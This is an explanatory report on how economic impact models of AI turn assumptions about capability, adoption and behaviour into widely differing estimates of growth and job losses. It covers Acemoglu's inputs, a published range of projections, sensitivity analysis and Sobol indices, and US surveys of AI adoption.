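# Modelling AI's effects on society when assumptions about adoption and behaviour drive the range of results

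## What impact models of AI calculate and why their results differ so much

An impact model of AI is a set of equations that turns assumptions about AI and its use into an estimated effect on society, such as extra national output, lost jobs or higher demand for electricity. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, banks, universities, international organisations and AI companies have all published such models, most of them about economic growth. The results matter to governments because a ministry that expects AI to displace 20,000 workers will plan a different retraining programme from one that expects 2 million.

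Published estimates of how much AI will add to annual economic growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Some of that spread comes from disagreement about what AI will be able to do, but much of it comes from guesses about which firms will adopt AI, what their staff will use it for, and how everyone else will respond. These guesses are easiest to see in the simplest impact model, which is a single multiplication.

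### The basic multiplication

Economists who study automation treat the economy as a long list of tasks, such as drafting a contract, checking an X-ray or driving a van. AI makes some of these tasks cheaper. To estimate what that does for the whole economy, multiply four numbers:

productivity gain ≈ *m* × *d* × *a* × *s*

The affected share, *m*, is the share of all work tasks that AI can usefully help with, weighting each task by the wages employers pay for it. Diffusion, *d*, is the share of occasions on which people do those tasks with AI. The gain per use, *a*, is how much more productive a task becomes when someone does it with AI. Labour's share of national income, *s*, is about 0.6 in the United States, and it converts a share of wages into a share of the whole economy. Multiplying the four numbers gives the rise in total factor productivity, or output for a given amount of labour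 and capital.

The formula rests on a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose bread makes up 2% of all spending and bakers find a way to make it 10% more cheaply. The whole economy then becomes about 0.2% more productive. Hulten's theorem applies the same weighting to any product, and later economists extended it to tasks. The theorem is an approximation and works best for small changes. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a first approximation of a larger model. In one of the paper's scenarios for 2030, the formula gives 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 × 0.6, or about 3.2%, while the full equations give 2.9%.

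Modellers often measure the gain per use in logarithms. This matters a lot for very large gains but hardly at all for small ones. A 10% cost saving, for example, is a logarithmic gain of 0.105.

### Acemoglu's inputs and where they come from

The best-known use of the multiplication is Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). Daron Acemoglu is an MIT economist who won the Nobel Prize in 2024. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, a survey of fourteen published estimates, lists the inputs from an earlier version of the paper. AI can touch 20% of US tasks. Firms will find it profitable to use AI on 23% of those within ten years. Each use saves 27% of the labour cost. Labour's weight has to be about 0.57 to reproduce Acemoglu's result:

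0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.0071

Acemoglu estimates that AI raises total factor productivity by 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. He then lowers the total to 0.53% because early experiments covered tasks that AI learns easily. The effect on GDP is somewhat larger because firms also invest more when productivity rises. Reyes (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Effects of AI Uncertainty*, gives Acemoglu's range for the increase in US GDP as 0.9 to 1.6% over the decade.

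All three of the main inputs rest on other people's studies, and it is worth looking at what those studies measured.

Acemoglu's 20% goes back to *GPTs are GPTs* by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023). They had people and GPT-4 judge whether a language model would let a worker finish each task in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, significantly faster at the same quality. About 15% of tasks met this standard with a language model alone, and between 47 and 56% did with software built on top of the model. Acemoglu's figure, which weights tasks by pay, is close to the lower result. Using 50% instead would make the ten-year gain about 1.8%. Eloundou and colleagues explicitly make no prediction about adoption, and they were rating the models of early 2023, which are far less capable than today's.

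The 23% is the least certain input. It comes from *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), a study of computer vision, meaning software that interprets images. For each of 414 visual tasks in US businesses, the study compares the cost of a vision system as good as the worker with the pay the firm would save. In its example, a bakery has five bakers on $48,000 each, who spend roughly 6% of their time checking ingredients. Automating the check would save about $14,000 a year, but engineering a custom system would cost $1,765,000 up front in the base case, so the bakery would not automate it. Across the economy, firms would find automation worthwhile for tasks that make up 23% of the pay for visual work.

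That number therefore applies to vision tasks, at the costs of the time, when each firm builds its own system to replace a person entirely. Acemoglu makes a considerable stretch by applying it to all the tasks AI can affect and treating it as the share that firms will automate within ten years. A lawyer who uses a chatbot, for example, pays for a subscription and needs no engineering team. Even for vision tasks, Svanberg and colleagues' estimate rises to as much as 33% when they change one cost assumption in AI's favour, and to 49% when they assume free data and computing and minimal engineering.

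The share can also be lower. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, a follow-up from much of the same MIT team, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) modelled firms that can automate part of a task and leave the rest to a worker. They estimated a share of about 11% when firms act alone, rising sharply if a single system serves every firm that does the task.

Other modellers have nonetheless used the 23% figure. According to Cunningham's notes, it appears in the International Monetary Fund's estimate for Europe and the Penn Wharton Budget Model's estimate for the United States. Three of the lowest published results therefore depend on the same study of image recognition, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

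Adhikari (2026) explains in *The AI Productivity Gap* that the 27% is the average result of two experiments from 2022 and 2023. In one, professional writers finished about 40% faster with an AI tool. In the other, call-centre staff resolved 14% more problems an hour. This average is used for the whole economy, though it covers only two kinds of work and one early generation of tools.

### The same formula with other inputs

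In 2023 the economists Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek did almost the same calculation as Acemoglu. They assumed that generative AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and that cognitive work accounts for 60% of the economy. Multiplying the two gives 18%, about 25 times Acemoglu's result. The two calculations use similar gains per use, 30% and 27%, but differ in reach and adoption. Baily and colleagues in effect assume that every cognitive worker uses AI for all their work, while Acemoglu assumes that AI changes 4.6% of tasks.

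Adhikari compares Acemoglu with the Economic Index that the AI company Anthropic compiles from the use of its chatbot, Claude. Anthropic estimates 1.8 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, or 0.7 to 1.2 after allowing for failed tasks and bottlenecks. Both calculations start from tasks worth 18 to 20% of wages, and Adhikari attributes the whole gap between the results to the gain per use. In Anthropic's data, people finish tasks nine to twelve times faster with Claude, which is 2.2 to 2.5 in logarithms, or eight to nine times Acemoglu's 0.27.

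The gain per use explains only part of the difference between the two estimates. Acemoglu multiplies by 0.23 to count only the tasks on which AI is cost-effective. Anthropic has no such term, so it in effect counts a task that some people do with Claude as one that everyone does with Claude. This amounts to multiplying by 1, which alone separates the two estimates by a factor of about four.

The speed-ups are somewhat doubtful because Claude estimated how long each task would take without AI, and people tend to bring it tasks they expect it to do well. But the models of late 2025 were much better than those in Acemoglu's experiments.

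### The published range

Much of the confusion about the range of results comes from mixing up scenarios, projections and forecasts. A scenario is a possible future that someone assumes. A projection is what a model calculates from chosen inputs. A forecast is what someone expects to happen. Few of the published numbers are forecasts, although commentators call nearly all of them that.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has published two sets of projections. Filippucci, Gal and Schief's *Miracle or Myth?* (2024) covers the United States. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (2025) extends the method to the other G7 countries and gives a range across three scenarios. Goldman Sachs and the European Central Bank have also published projections. The highest projections come from a scenario by Korinek and Donghyun Suh,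 in which AI can do all human work within twenty years, and from GATE, a model by the research group Epoch AI.

Real forecasts are rarer. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked academic economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, people with a record of accurate forecasting and the general public what they expected. The table lists these figures in rough order of size. Those for the banks, the IMF, Penn Wharton, Baily and colleagues, Korinek and Suh, and GATE come from Cunningham's survey.

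| Source | Published figure | Extra growth, percentage points a year | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, US | 0.71% total factor productivity in ten years | 0.07 | Projection |
| Penn Wharton, US | 1.5% productivity and GDP by 2035 | 0.15 | Projection |
| IMF, Europe | About 1% productivity in five years | 0.2 | Projection |
| European Central Bank, euro area | 2.9% total factor productivity in ten years | 0.3 | Projection |
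| *Miracle or Myth?*, US | 0.25–0.6 points a year of total factor productivity | 0.25–0.6 (labour productivity 0.4–0.9) | Projection |
| Karger and colleagues, US | 2.5% total GDP growth, against an official and private baseline of 2.0% | About 0.5 | Forecast |
| *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* | 0.4–1.3 points a year of labour productivity where exposure is high; up to 50% less in several other countries | 0.4–1.3 | Projection |
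| Goldman Sachs, US | Just under 1.5 points a year of labour productivity, once adoption is widespread | 1.5 | Projection |
| Anthropic's Economic Index, US | 1.8 points a year, or 0.7–1.2 after adjustments | 0.7–1.8 | Projection |
| Karger and colleagues, if AI progress is rapid | About 4% total GDP growth | About 2 | Conditional forecast |
| Baily and colleagues, US | 18% in ten years, plus 1 point of faster growth | 2.8 | Scenario |
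| Korinek and Suh | 18% total growth | About 16 | Scenario |
| GATE, world | 30% total growth | About 27 | Projection |

The 30% and 18% figures are total growth rates, so reporting them as growth added by AI counts ordinary growth twice. GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, has said that 30% is not a personal prediction for the next ten years.

The rows also mix total factor productivity, labour productivity and GDP, which move together but by different amounts. Lists of estimates sometimes include 1.5 points from the Bank for International Settlements, but its economists took that figure from earlier work as an assumption for their model, so it adds no independent evidence.

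### What AI can do and what people do with it

AI's capabilities largely determine the affected share and much of the gain per use. Diffusion is a behavioural parameter, a number representing what people, firms or governments do with AI. The productivity sum leaves out two other behavioural parameters. The automation share, ψ, is the fraction of AI use in which AI does the task instead of helping a worker do it. The reinstatement ratio, ρ, is the number of new tasks created for people per task automated.

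The productivity calculation leaves out the share of AI use that is automation (ψ) and the number of new tasks people gain for each one lost (ρ) because, as Korinek and colleagues explain, productivity rises by the same amount whether AI replaces the worker or assists. Both are decisive for jobs, however. In the same model, the share of tasks that labour loses is *m* × *d* × ψ × (1 − ρ), where *m* is the affected share and *d* is diffusion. The values of *m* (0.30) and *d* (0.40) used here come from the example for 2030, while those of ψ and ρ are invented. If half of AI use is automation and people gain one new task for every five lost, labour loses 4.8% of its tasks. With the same technology, the loss is 1.2% if a fifth of AI use is automation and people regain half of what they lose.

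For vision tasks, it is unusually easy to separate what AI can do from what is worth adopting. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* reports that 80% of these tasks are technically feasible to automate, but only 23%, measured by pay, are also cost-effective. The gap depends mostly on how big firms are, what they pay and whether they share systems.

Assumptions about what AI can do are sometimes hard to separate from assumptions about adoption. A task may count as out of reach for AI only because nobody has reorganised the work around AI. For example, software cannot check a delivery against an order if the warehouse keeps its orders on paper. Svanberg and colleagues take the present division of work into tasks as given, and acknowledge that deeper changes, like those that followed electrification, could matter far more in the long run. The jump from 15% to around half of all tasks in Eloundou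 and colleagues' ratings also involves both kinds of assumption, since it depends on software that somebody has to decide to build. Models also treat the automation share differently. Korinek and colleagues treat it as a fact about the technology, while Li and colleagues have firms choose how far to automate by comparing costs.

Experts' disagreement about AI's impact seems to come more from what they expect to happen once AI is capable than from how fast they expect it to progress. Karger and colleagues collected forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, which let them separate beliefs about the technology from beliefs about its consequences. Disagreement about the long-run economy came mainly from beliefs about the consequences, which include adoption but also investment, wages and government policy.

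### Kinds of uncertainty

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers that go into an equation. For example, Acemoglu and Anthropic use the same formula but disagree about whether AI saves a quarter or nine tenths of the time a task takes.

Structural uncertainty is doubt about which equations are right. The basic multiplication gives a one-off rise in the level of productivity. If AI also does research that leads to better AI, growth could keep accelerating, which no value of *m*, *d* or *a* can represent.

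Deep uncertainty exists when experts, or the parties to a decision, do not know or cannot agree on the right model or probabilities. A life insurer is in the opposite position, because it has good tables for how many customers will die even though it cannot predict when a given customer will. Reyes bases this distinction on the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 separated risk, where probabilities are known or can be estimated, from uncertainty, where they are neither known nor estimable. A finance ministry choosing between Acemoglu's projection and Korinek and Suh's scenario has no equivalent of the insurer's tables.

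An integrated assessment model joins several fields in one system. Climate economists built the first well-known ones, such as William Nordhaus's DICE, in which production causes emissions, emissions cause warming, and warming reduces production. GATE, a similar model for AI, links investment in computing to automation and automation to growth.

### The same chain for road traffic

The chain of reach, use and effect per use also works outside economics. In an invented example, driverless cars can handle the roads that carry 40% of a country's traffic, and travellers choose them for a quarter of the distance they cover there. Running empty between passengers adds 20% to the distance the cars drive with passengers. Traffic therefore rises by 2% (0.40 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.02).

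If strangers share the cars, so that each kilometre switched to a driverless car needs 30% less driving, the product becomes 0.40 × 0.25 × −0.30. Traffic then falls by 3%. The cars are the same in both cases, so whether traffic rises or falls depends on whether people are willing to share them with strangers.

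## Finding which assumptions drive the range

In the driverless-car example, a single assumption determined whether traffic rose or fell. Most impact models have many more inputs, and it is hard to tell from a list which ones matter. To find out, a modeller can run a sensitivity analysis, which involves changing the inputs, recording how far the result moves, and working out how much each input contributed. A ministry can then spend its money on measuring the inputs that matter and stop arguing about the rest.

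The modeller chooses the output, gives each input a range, varies the inputs one at a time, and then varies them all together. Statisticians call the last step global sensitivity analysis.

### The Anthropic Institute model

Korinek and colleagues published their model in September 2026 through the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic. It covers the United States up to 2030, and its main inputs are *m*, *d*, *a*, ψ and ρ.

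The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) employ 62% of workers, and AI affects only the tasks in these occupations. Cognitive workers who lose their jobs look for new ones, mostly in the other group, and unemployment rises because the search takes time.

Korinek and colleagues run the model for three scenarios and attach no probabilities to them. All three start from the same estimates for mid-2026, when AI could help with 14% of tasks and people used it about 10% of the time when it could. The inputs then rise at a different speed in each scenario.

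| | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected share, *m* | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Diffusion, *d* | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Gain per use, *a* | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Automation share, ψ | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Reinstatement ratio, ρ | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results for 2030** | | | |
| GDP above the path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| Productivity above the path without AI | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
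| Change in cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment rate (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The 2030 inputs are assumptions, though most have some evidence behind them. The values of *m* run from the low end to near the high end of the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. In about half of the conversations on Claude's chat website, the user hands over the whole task, which looks like automation. The share is about three quarters for businesses that connect their own software to Claude. An earlier study by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that new tasks in the United States roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987 and ran at about half their number from 1987 to 2017. The extreme scenario's value of zero for new tasks has no precedent in that record.

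Every input becomes more disruptive from left to right, so the table does not show which of them causes the gap between 1.6% and 32.4%.

### Choosing the output and the ranges

The output should be one number with a date, such as GDP in 2030 compared with GDP in 2030 without AI. "The impact of AI" is too vague, because an input that barely affects GDP may strongly affect unemployment.

A useful range for an input runs from the lowest to the highest value that the evidence allows, so it is wide for inputs that nobody knows well and narrow for the others. The modeller also has to decide how likely the values in between are. Modellers sometimes raise and lower every input by the same percentage instead, say 10%. For a simple product such as *m* × *d* × *a*, this can't show which input matters most, because a 10% rise in any of the three raises the result by 10%.

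### Varying one input at a time

Changing one input while holding the others fixed is easy to do and explain. Korinek and colleagues do this for two inputs that have the same value in all three scenarios.

One assumption that drives the range is wage rigidity, or how slowly employers cut the pay of cognitive workers when demand for them falls. In the extreme scenario, going from fully flexible to very rigid wages lowers the GDP gain from 36.6% to 29.2% and raises unemployment among cognitive workers from 2.6% to 24.0%. Wage rigidity is therefore one of the most important inputs for a labour ministry, but it matters much less to a finance ministry interested only in GDP.

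The other is the supply of capital, or how readily investors provide more computers, buildings and machines when the return on them rises. In the substantial scenario, GDP is 6.4% above its path without AI if supply responds weakly, and 10.0% above if investors provide any amount at an unchanged return. In the extreme scenario, where AI is more powerful, the same change raises the gain from 21.3% to 43.3%, an increase about six times as large in percentage points.

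Two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. One-at-a-time tests miss interactions because they never move two inputs together. For example, with the modest values and a labour share of 0.6, the basic multiplication from Hulten's theorem gives a productivity gain of 0.72%. Raising only *m* to its extreme value adds 1.1 percentage points, raising only *d* adds 1.4, and raising only *a* adds 1.2, for a total of 3.7 points. Raising all three at once adds 13.7 points, so the separate tests account for only about a quarter of the increase.

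The ranking of the inputs can also depend on the starting scenario. Diffusion matters most in the modest scenario. If each input is instead moved between its lowest and highest values from the substantial scenario, the gain per use matters most, by a small margin.

Some combinations of assumptions also lead to results that no published scenario contains. Workers' total income rises slightly in all three scenarios, but not in a mixture that Korinek and colleagues tried. They kept *m*, *d* and *a* at their substantial values and assumed that AI replaces workers as often as in the extreme scenario, that no new tasks appear, that displaced workers find it very hard to switch occupations, and that capital supply responds weakly. GDP was still 7.2% above its path without AI, but workers' total income fell by an amount equal to 4.3% of GDP.

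### Varying everything together

In a global analysis, the modeller draws a random value for every input from its range, runs the model, and repeats this thousands of times. The modeller then measures the spread of the results by their variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, and divides that variance among the inputs. This is usually done with Sobol indices.

The first-order index of an input is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the true value of that input and nothing else. For an output *Y* and an input *x*, it is

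*S* = 1 − E(Var[*Y* | *x*]) / Var(*Y*)

Var[*Y* | *x*] is the variance left in *Y* once *x* is known, and E is the average over all the values *x* might take.

An input's total index is the share of the variance in results that would remain, on average, if every other input were known. It includes the input's own effect and all its interactions with other inputs, so it is never smaller than the first-order index. If an input has a high first-order index, measuring it better will narrow the range of results. If its total index is close to zero, the modeller can fix it at any value within its own range with almost no effect on the results.

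To estimate both indices, the modeller draws two sets of random inputs. For each input in turn, the modeller runs the model on the first set with that input's values replaced by those from the second. Comparing the new results with those from the first set, where only that input differs, gives the total index. Comparing them with those from the second set, where only that input is the same, gives the first-order index. With six inputs and 10,000 draws per set, this takes 80,000 runs. A spreadsheet can do that quickly, but a simulation that needs an hour per run would take one computer about nine years. Modellers with slow simulations therefore often use one-at-a-time tests first to discard the least important inputs.

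*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives an example of very large interactions between inputs. It models whether AI that does AI research could keep speeding up AI progress with no additional chips or human researchers. In the model, this happens only if both the range of research tasks AI can do and its efficiency, the amount of research it does with a given amount of computing, grow fast enough. Tadepalli set ranges for six inputs and ran the model on 200,000 random combinations. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of them.

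The first-order index is 0.45 for efficiency progress, 0.11 for growth in research staff, and 0.02 or less for each of the other four inputs. The six indices add up to 0.61, so interactions account for the remaining 39% of the variance. The interactions are large because the outcome is a yes or no that requires both conditions, so fast progress on one has no effect if the other fails. Tadepalli also calculates that knowing all five other inputs would remove 24% of the variance, so the total index of efficiency progress is 0.76.

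This result suggests that human behaviour does not drive the range in every model of AI. Efficiency progress is a fact about the technology, and published estimates of it differ tenfold. Studying how firms adopt AI would do little to narrow this model's range.

### What drives the productivity result

The product *m* × *d* × *a* makes global analysis easy to follow. It is 0.012 in the modest scenario and 0.24 in the extreme one, a 20-fold difference. Multiplied by the labour share, it comes close to the full model's productivity gains, so it is a fair stand-in for them.

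Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the gap can be divided among the inputs. Between the modest and extreme scenarios, the affected share *m* rises 2.5-fold, diffusion *d* threefold and the gain per use *a* 2.67-fold. The logarithms of these ratios are 0.92, 1.10 and 0.98, which add up to 3.00, the logarithm of the 20-fold gap. The affected share therefore accounts for 31% of the gap, diffusion for 37% and the gain per use for 33%, so none of them dominates.

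Dividing the variance among the inputs gives a similar answer. Suppose each input has a log-uniform distribution between its modest and extreme values, so that intervals covering the same percentage rise are equally likely. The variance of each input's logarithm is then proportional to the square of the width of its range on a log scale. The shares become 28% for *m*, 40% for *d* and 32% for *a*, because squaring increases the share of the input with the widest range, *d*.

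These are shares of the variance of the logarithm. For the product itself, the first-order indices are 26%, 37% and 30%, and interactions make up the rest. The total indices are 31%, 43% and 35%. The ranking is the same, and interactions are small because no range is very wide.

The ranking is much less stable when the ranges change. Diffusion in 2030 ranges from 0.2 to 0.6 in the scenarios. Someone who thinks firms might use AI hardly at all or almost everywhere could reasonably choose 0.1 to 0.9.

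Ranges can also come from an August 2026 survey in which Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 US adults how many of eight tasks AI would be able to do by 2030, how widely people would use it, and how much time it would save. The middle half of the answers to each question runs from 0.20 to 0.59 for *m*, 0.22 to 0.61 for *d* and 0.09 to 1.02 for *a*. The range for *a* is very wide because about 30% of respondents expect AI to save no time, even on tasks that suit it, while 49% expect it to at least halve the time.

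| Ranges | Affected share, *m* | Diffusion, *d* | Gain per use, *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest to extreme scenario | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| The same, but with *d* from 0.1 to 0.9 | 13% | 73% | 15% |
| Middle half of the public's answers | 14% | 13% | 73% |

The formula is the same in every row, but a report could truthfully state that adoption drives three quarters of the uncertainty or an eighth of it, depending on the ranges it uses. A claim that one assumption "dominates" therefore means little without those ranges, and whoever makes the claim should publish them. The public's answers are weak evidence about what AI will do, but they show how much the choice of ranges matters.

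The calculation also treats the inputs as independent, but they probably are not, because firms are likely to use AI more if it is more capable. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the median economist expects generative AI to assist with 8% of US work hours in 2030 if AI progress is slow and 24% if it is rapid. If *m*, *d* and *a* always rose and fell together, the variance of the logarithm of the product would be about three times as large as with independent inputs. Asking which input was responsible for the range would also make little sense, because learning one would reveal the others.

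One way to deal with this is to run the model on each respondent's own set of answers, as Korinek and colleagues did for the 3,259 people who had answered every question. That preserves any tendency for people who expect very capable AI to expect wide use as well. The middle half of the resulting GDP gains runs from 3% to 19%.

### What drives the displacement result

A ministry planning a programme for displaced workers needs a different output, the share of tasks that labour loses. This share, *m* × *d* × ψ × (1 − ρ), is 1% in the modest scenario, 6.75% in the substantial one and 27% in the extreme one. In a hypothetical country with 10 million workers, that equals the work of 100,000, 675,000 and 2.7 million people. Fewer people would lose their jobs, because some would move to other tasks without being laid off.

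The 27-fold gap divides in the same way as before. The affected share accounts for 28% of it, diffusion for 33%, the automation share for 18% and reinstatement for 21%. The gain per use no longer appears because, although it matters a great deal for productivity, it does not change how many tasks AI takes over in this formula. The three behavioural parameters, diffusion, automation and reinstatement, make up 72% of the gap. For productivity, diffusion is the only behavioural parameter, and it accounts for 37% of the gap.

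Which assumption matters most also depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. If new tasks could almost match automated ones in the coming years, as they did after the Second World War, ρ might be as high as 0.95 instead of 0.50. With log-uniform ranges, reinstatement would then account for 79% of the variance in the logarithm of displacement, up from 17%. Whether AI creates new work for people is the least certain input, and the scenarios leave out the most favourable part of the historical record.

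GDP also depends on whether firms use AI to displace workers or to assist them, although the productivity formula leaves this out. When AI takes over a task, firms pay for computing and other capital to do it, and the worker becomes available for something else. The economy then has more capital and almost as many workers, so it produces more. In the substantial scenario, the approximate version of the model adds about 5.4% to GDP for productivity gains on each task and 6.75% for displacement. Other effects subtract about 3.5%.

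### When no assumption dominates

Sometimes the analysis finds no main driver. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each kind, they calculated the expected annual loss by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt does. The first two factors depend on what attackers choose to do with AI, and the other two more on how good the AI is.

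To find out why AI raises the expected loss, Murray and colleagues divided the logarithm of the increase among the four factors, the method used above for productivity. No factor was the largest contributor for all nine kinds of attack, and the number of attempts per attacker was not the largest for any of them.

They also studied how much each of the four factors adds to the uncertainty and found that the contributions were about equal. They used Borgonovo's delta, which measures how much the whole distribution of results shifts when one factor becomes known. It suits losses from cyberattacks better than Sobol indices, which are based on variance, because a few extreme losses can make up most of the variance.

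That even result may partly reflect the source of the estimates, most of which came from language models simulating experts. Nine human specialists gave estimates for only one kind of attack, ransomware against smaller firms. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the humans did, and their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. With more human estimates, the ranges for quantities might be wider, and quantities might account for more of the uncertainty.

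### What experts disagree about

Sensitivity analysis can also be applied to people's opinions. Karger and colleagues measured how much of the spread in economists' forecasts comes from beliefs about AI progress and how much from beliefs about its consequences. Each economist gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and low, middle and high forecasts of GDP growth, both overall and assuming rapid progress. Karger and colleagues fitted a curve to each economist's forecasts and worked out the implied forecast if progress is not rapid. They then divided the variance of all the forecasts into four parts.

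| Source of the spread in forecasts of US GDP growth for 2030 | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty at a given level of AI progress | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth at a given level of AI progress | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about AI progress | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about AI progress | 0.3% |

The largest part of the range comes mostly from ordinary uncertainty about the economy, not from disagreement about AI. Economists would be unsure about growth in 2030 even without AI, because of recessions, trade wars and policy changes. Reporting results as the difference from a path without AI removes most of this uncertainty, which is a good reason to choose that output.

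Nearly all of the remaining disagreement is about consequences. The same is true of labour force participation, the share of adults who work or look for work. In forecasts for 2050, disagreement about consequences accounts for 39.7% of the variance and disagreement about AI progress for 0.2%.

Economists disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is, and the middle half of them put the chance at anything from 7% to 20%. But the median economist expects growth of 3.3% a year if progress is rapid and 2.5% overall, so raising the chance from 7% to 20% adds only about a tenth of a percentage point to an economist's growth forecast. The 0.3% is small mainly because economists expect even very capable AI to have a modest effect on growth.

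The method has some problems. Karger and colleagues left out 11 to 21% of economists' answers, depending on the question, because they led to impossible results such as a negative variance. They also had to treat slow and moderate progress as one case, so an economist who expects slow progress and one who expects moderate progress may seem to disagree about consequences. This probably matters little for growth, because the median forecasts for the two cases are close, at 2.0% and 2.6%.

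A more serious problem is that the analysis assumes everyone pictures rapid progress the same way. The survey described it in some detail, and economists' written explanations suggest that they understood it similarly. But if one economist imagines much more powerful AI than another, the analysis counts their disagreement about technology as one about economics.

Tom Cunningham came to the opposite conclusion in 2025, in a passage that Karger and colleagues quote: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thought the main dispute was over how fast AI would improve and that adoption mattered less.

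The two conclusions can be reconciled because they concern different forecasts. The two highest figures in Cunningham's survey, from GATE and from Korinek and Suh, depend on AI taking over most or all work, and no plausible change in adoption would raise Acemoglu's estimate to match them. So Cunningham is probably right about the extremes of the published range. Karger and colleagues studied 69 economists, few of whom expect growth near 30%, and that study's finding is the better guide to disputes among people who share the same broad picture of AI.

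Karger and colleagues also list the reasons economists gave for expecting only modest growth from much better AI, and slow adoption is only one of them. Some expected ageing populations, trade wars and falling immigration to offset part of the gain. Others pointed to shortages of electricity and chips, or to work that still needs people and slows the work around it. Several cited electricity, cars and personal computers, which were in wide use for decades before productivity rose.

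## Setting the speed and ceiling of adoption

Diffusion, *d*, is the share of suitable occasions on which people use AI. It accounts for more of the gap between Korinek and colleagues' modest and extreme productivity results than any other input, but no survey measures it. Surveys count the firms or workers that use AI, or the hours workers spend using it. A modeller has to estimate *d* from one of these measures, then guess how fast it will rise and where it will stop.

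### What the surveys count

The best-known US figure for AI adoption comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Every two weeks the bureau asks 200,000 firms whether they used AI in any business function, and about 20,000 answer. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025. The share rises to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees, because large firms use AI more and employ most people.

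The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's survey of senior executives found in November 2025 that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that use AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, attributes much of the gap between 18% and 78% to the small firms that dominate the Census sample. But weighting the Census answers by number of employees closes only 14 of the 60 points. The rest probably comes from causes that Allen lists as secondary. Firms may take the Census question to mean substantial use, some respondents do not know what their colleagues do, and executives may feel pressure to report that their firm uses AI.

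The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming use the Real-Time Population Survey to ask workers about generative AI. Their quarterly results appear in the St. Louis Fed's FRED data series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* and in FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* has later readings, from August 2026, which are lower. Use may not have fallen, however, because surveys disagree about the direction of change. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that one team found a decrease in use at work, while Gallup and Bick's team found continued growth.

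Payment records are another source of adoption data. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes an index from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. The index counts a firm as an adopter in a given month if it paid for an AI product that month. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports what appears to be the same index as a share of "all businesses", but the index covers only Ramp's own sample, which may well be keener on new software than the average firm.

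The latest Census figures below come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the survey by the consultancy Kent Applied, and from Willison (2026), *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, which breaks the survey down by firm size.

| What the figure counts | Reading | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI in any function | 24.6% | Early October 2026 | Kent Applied |
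| The same, firms with 250 or more staff | 40.7% | Average of six rounds to October 2026 | Willison |
| Firms paying for AI, Ramp sample | 55.9% | September 2026 | Benaich |
| Workers using generative AI for their job | 45.2% | Second quarter of 2026 | FRED |
| The same | 40.5% | August 2026 | Harvard University |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 6.3% | Second quarter of 2026 | FRED Blog |
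| The same | 5.3% | August 2026 | Harvard University |

### From the share of firms to the share of work

The Census survey counts a firm as an adopter even if it uses AI in only one part of the business. Suppose a firm has 100 employees, each with the same amount of work that AI could help with, and 40 of them use AI, each for a quarter of that work. Diffusion in that firm is 10%, but the firm counts fully towards the share of adopters.

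Many firms that adopt AI use it only in limited ways. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms use AI, but the executives' own use averaged 1.5 hours a week, about 4% of a 40-hour week. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calls adoption "widespread but shallow" because in most occupations and tasks fewer than half of workers use it.

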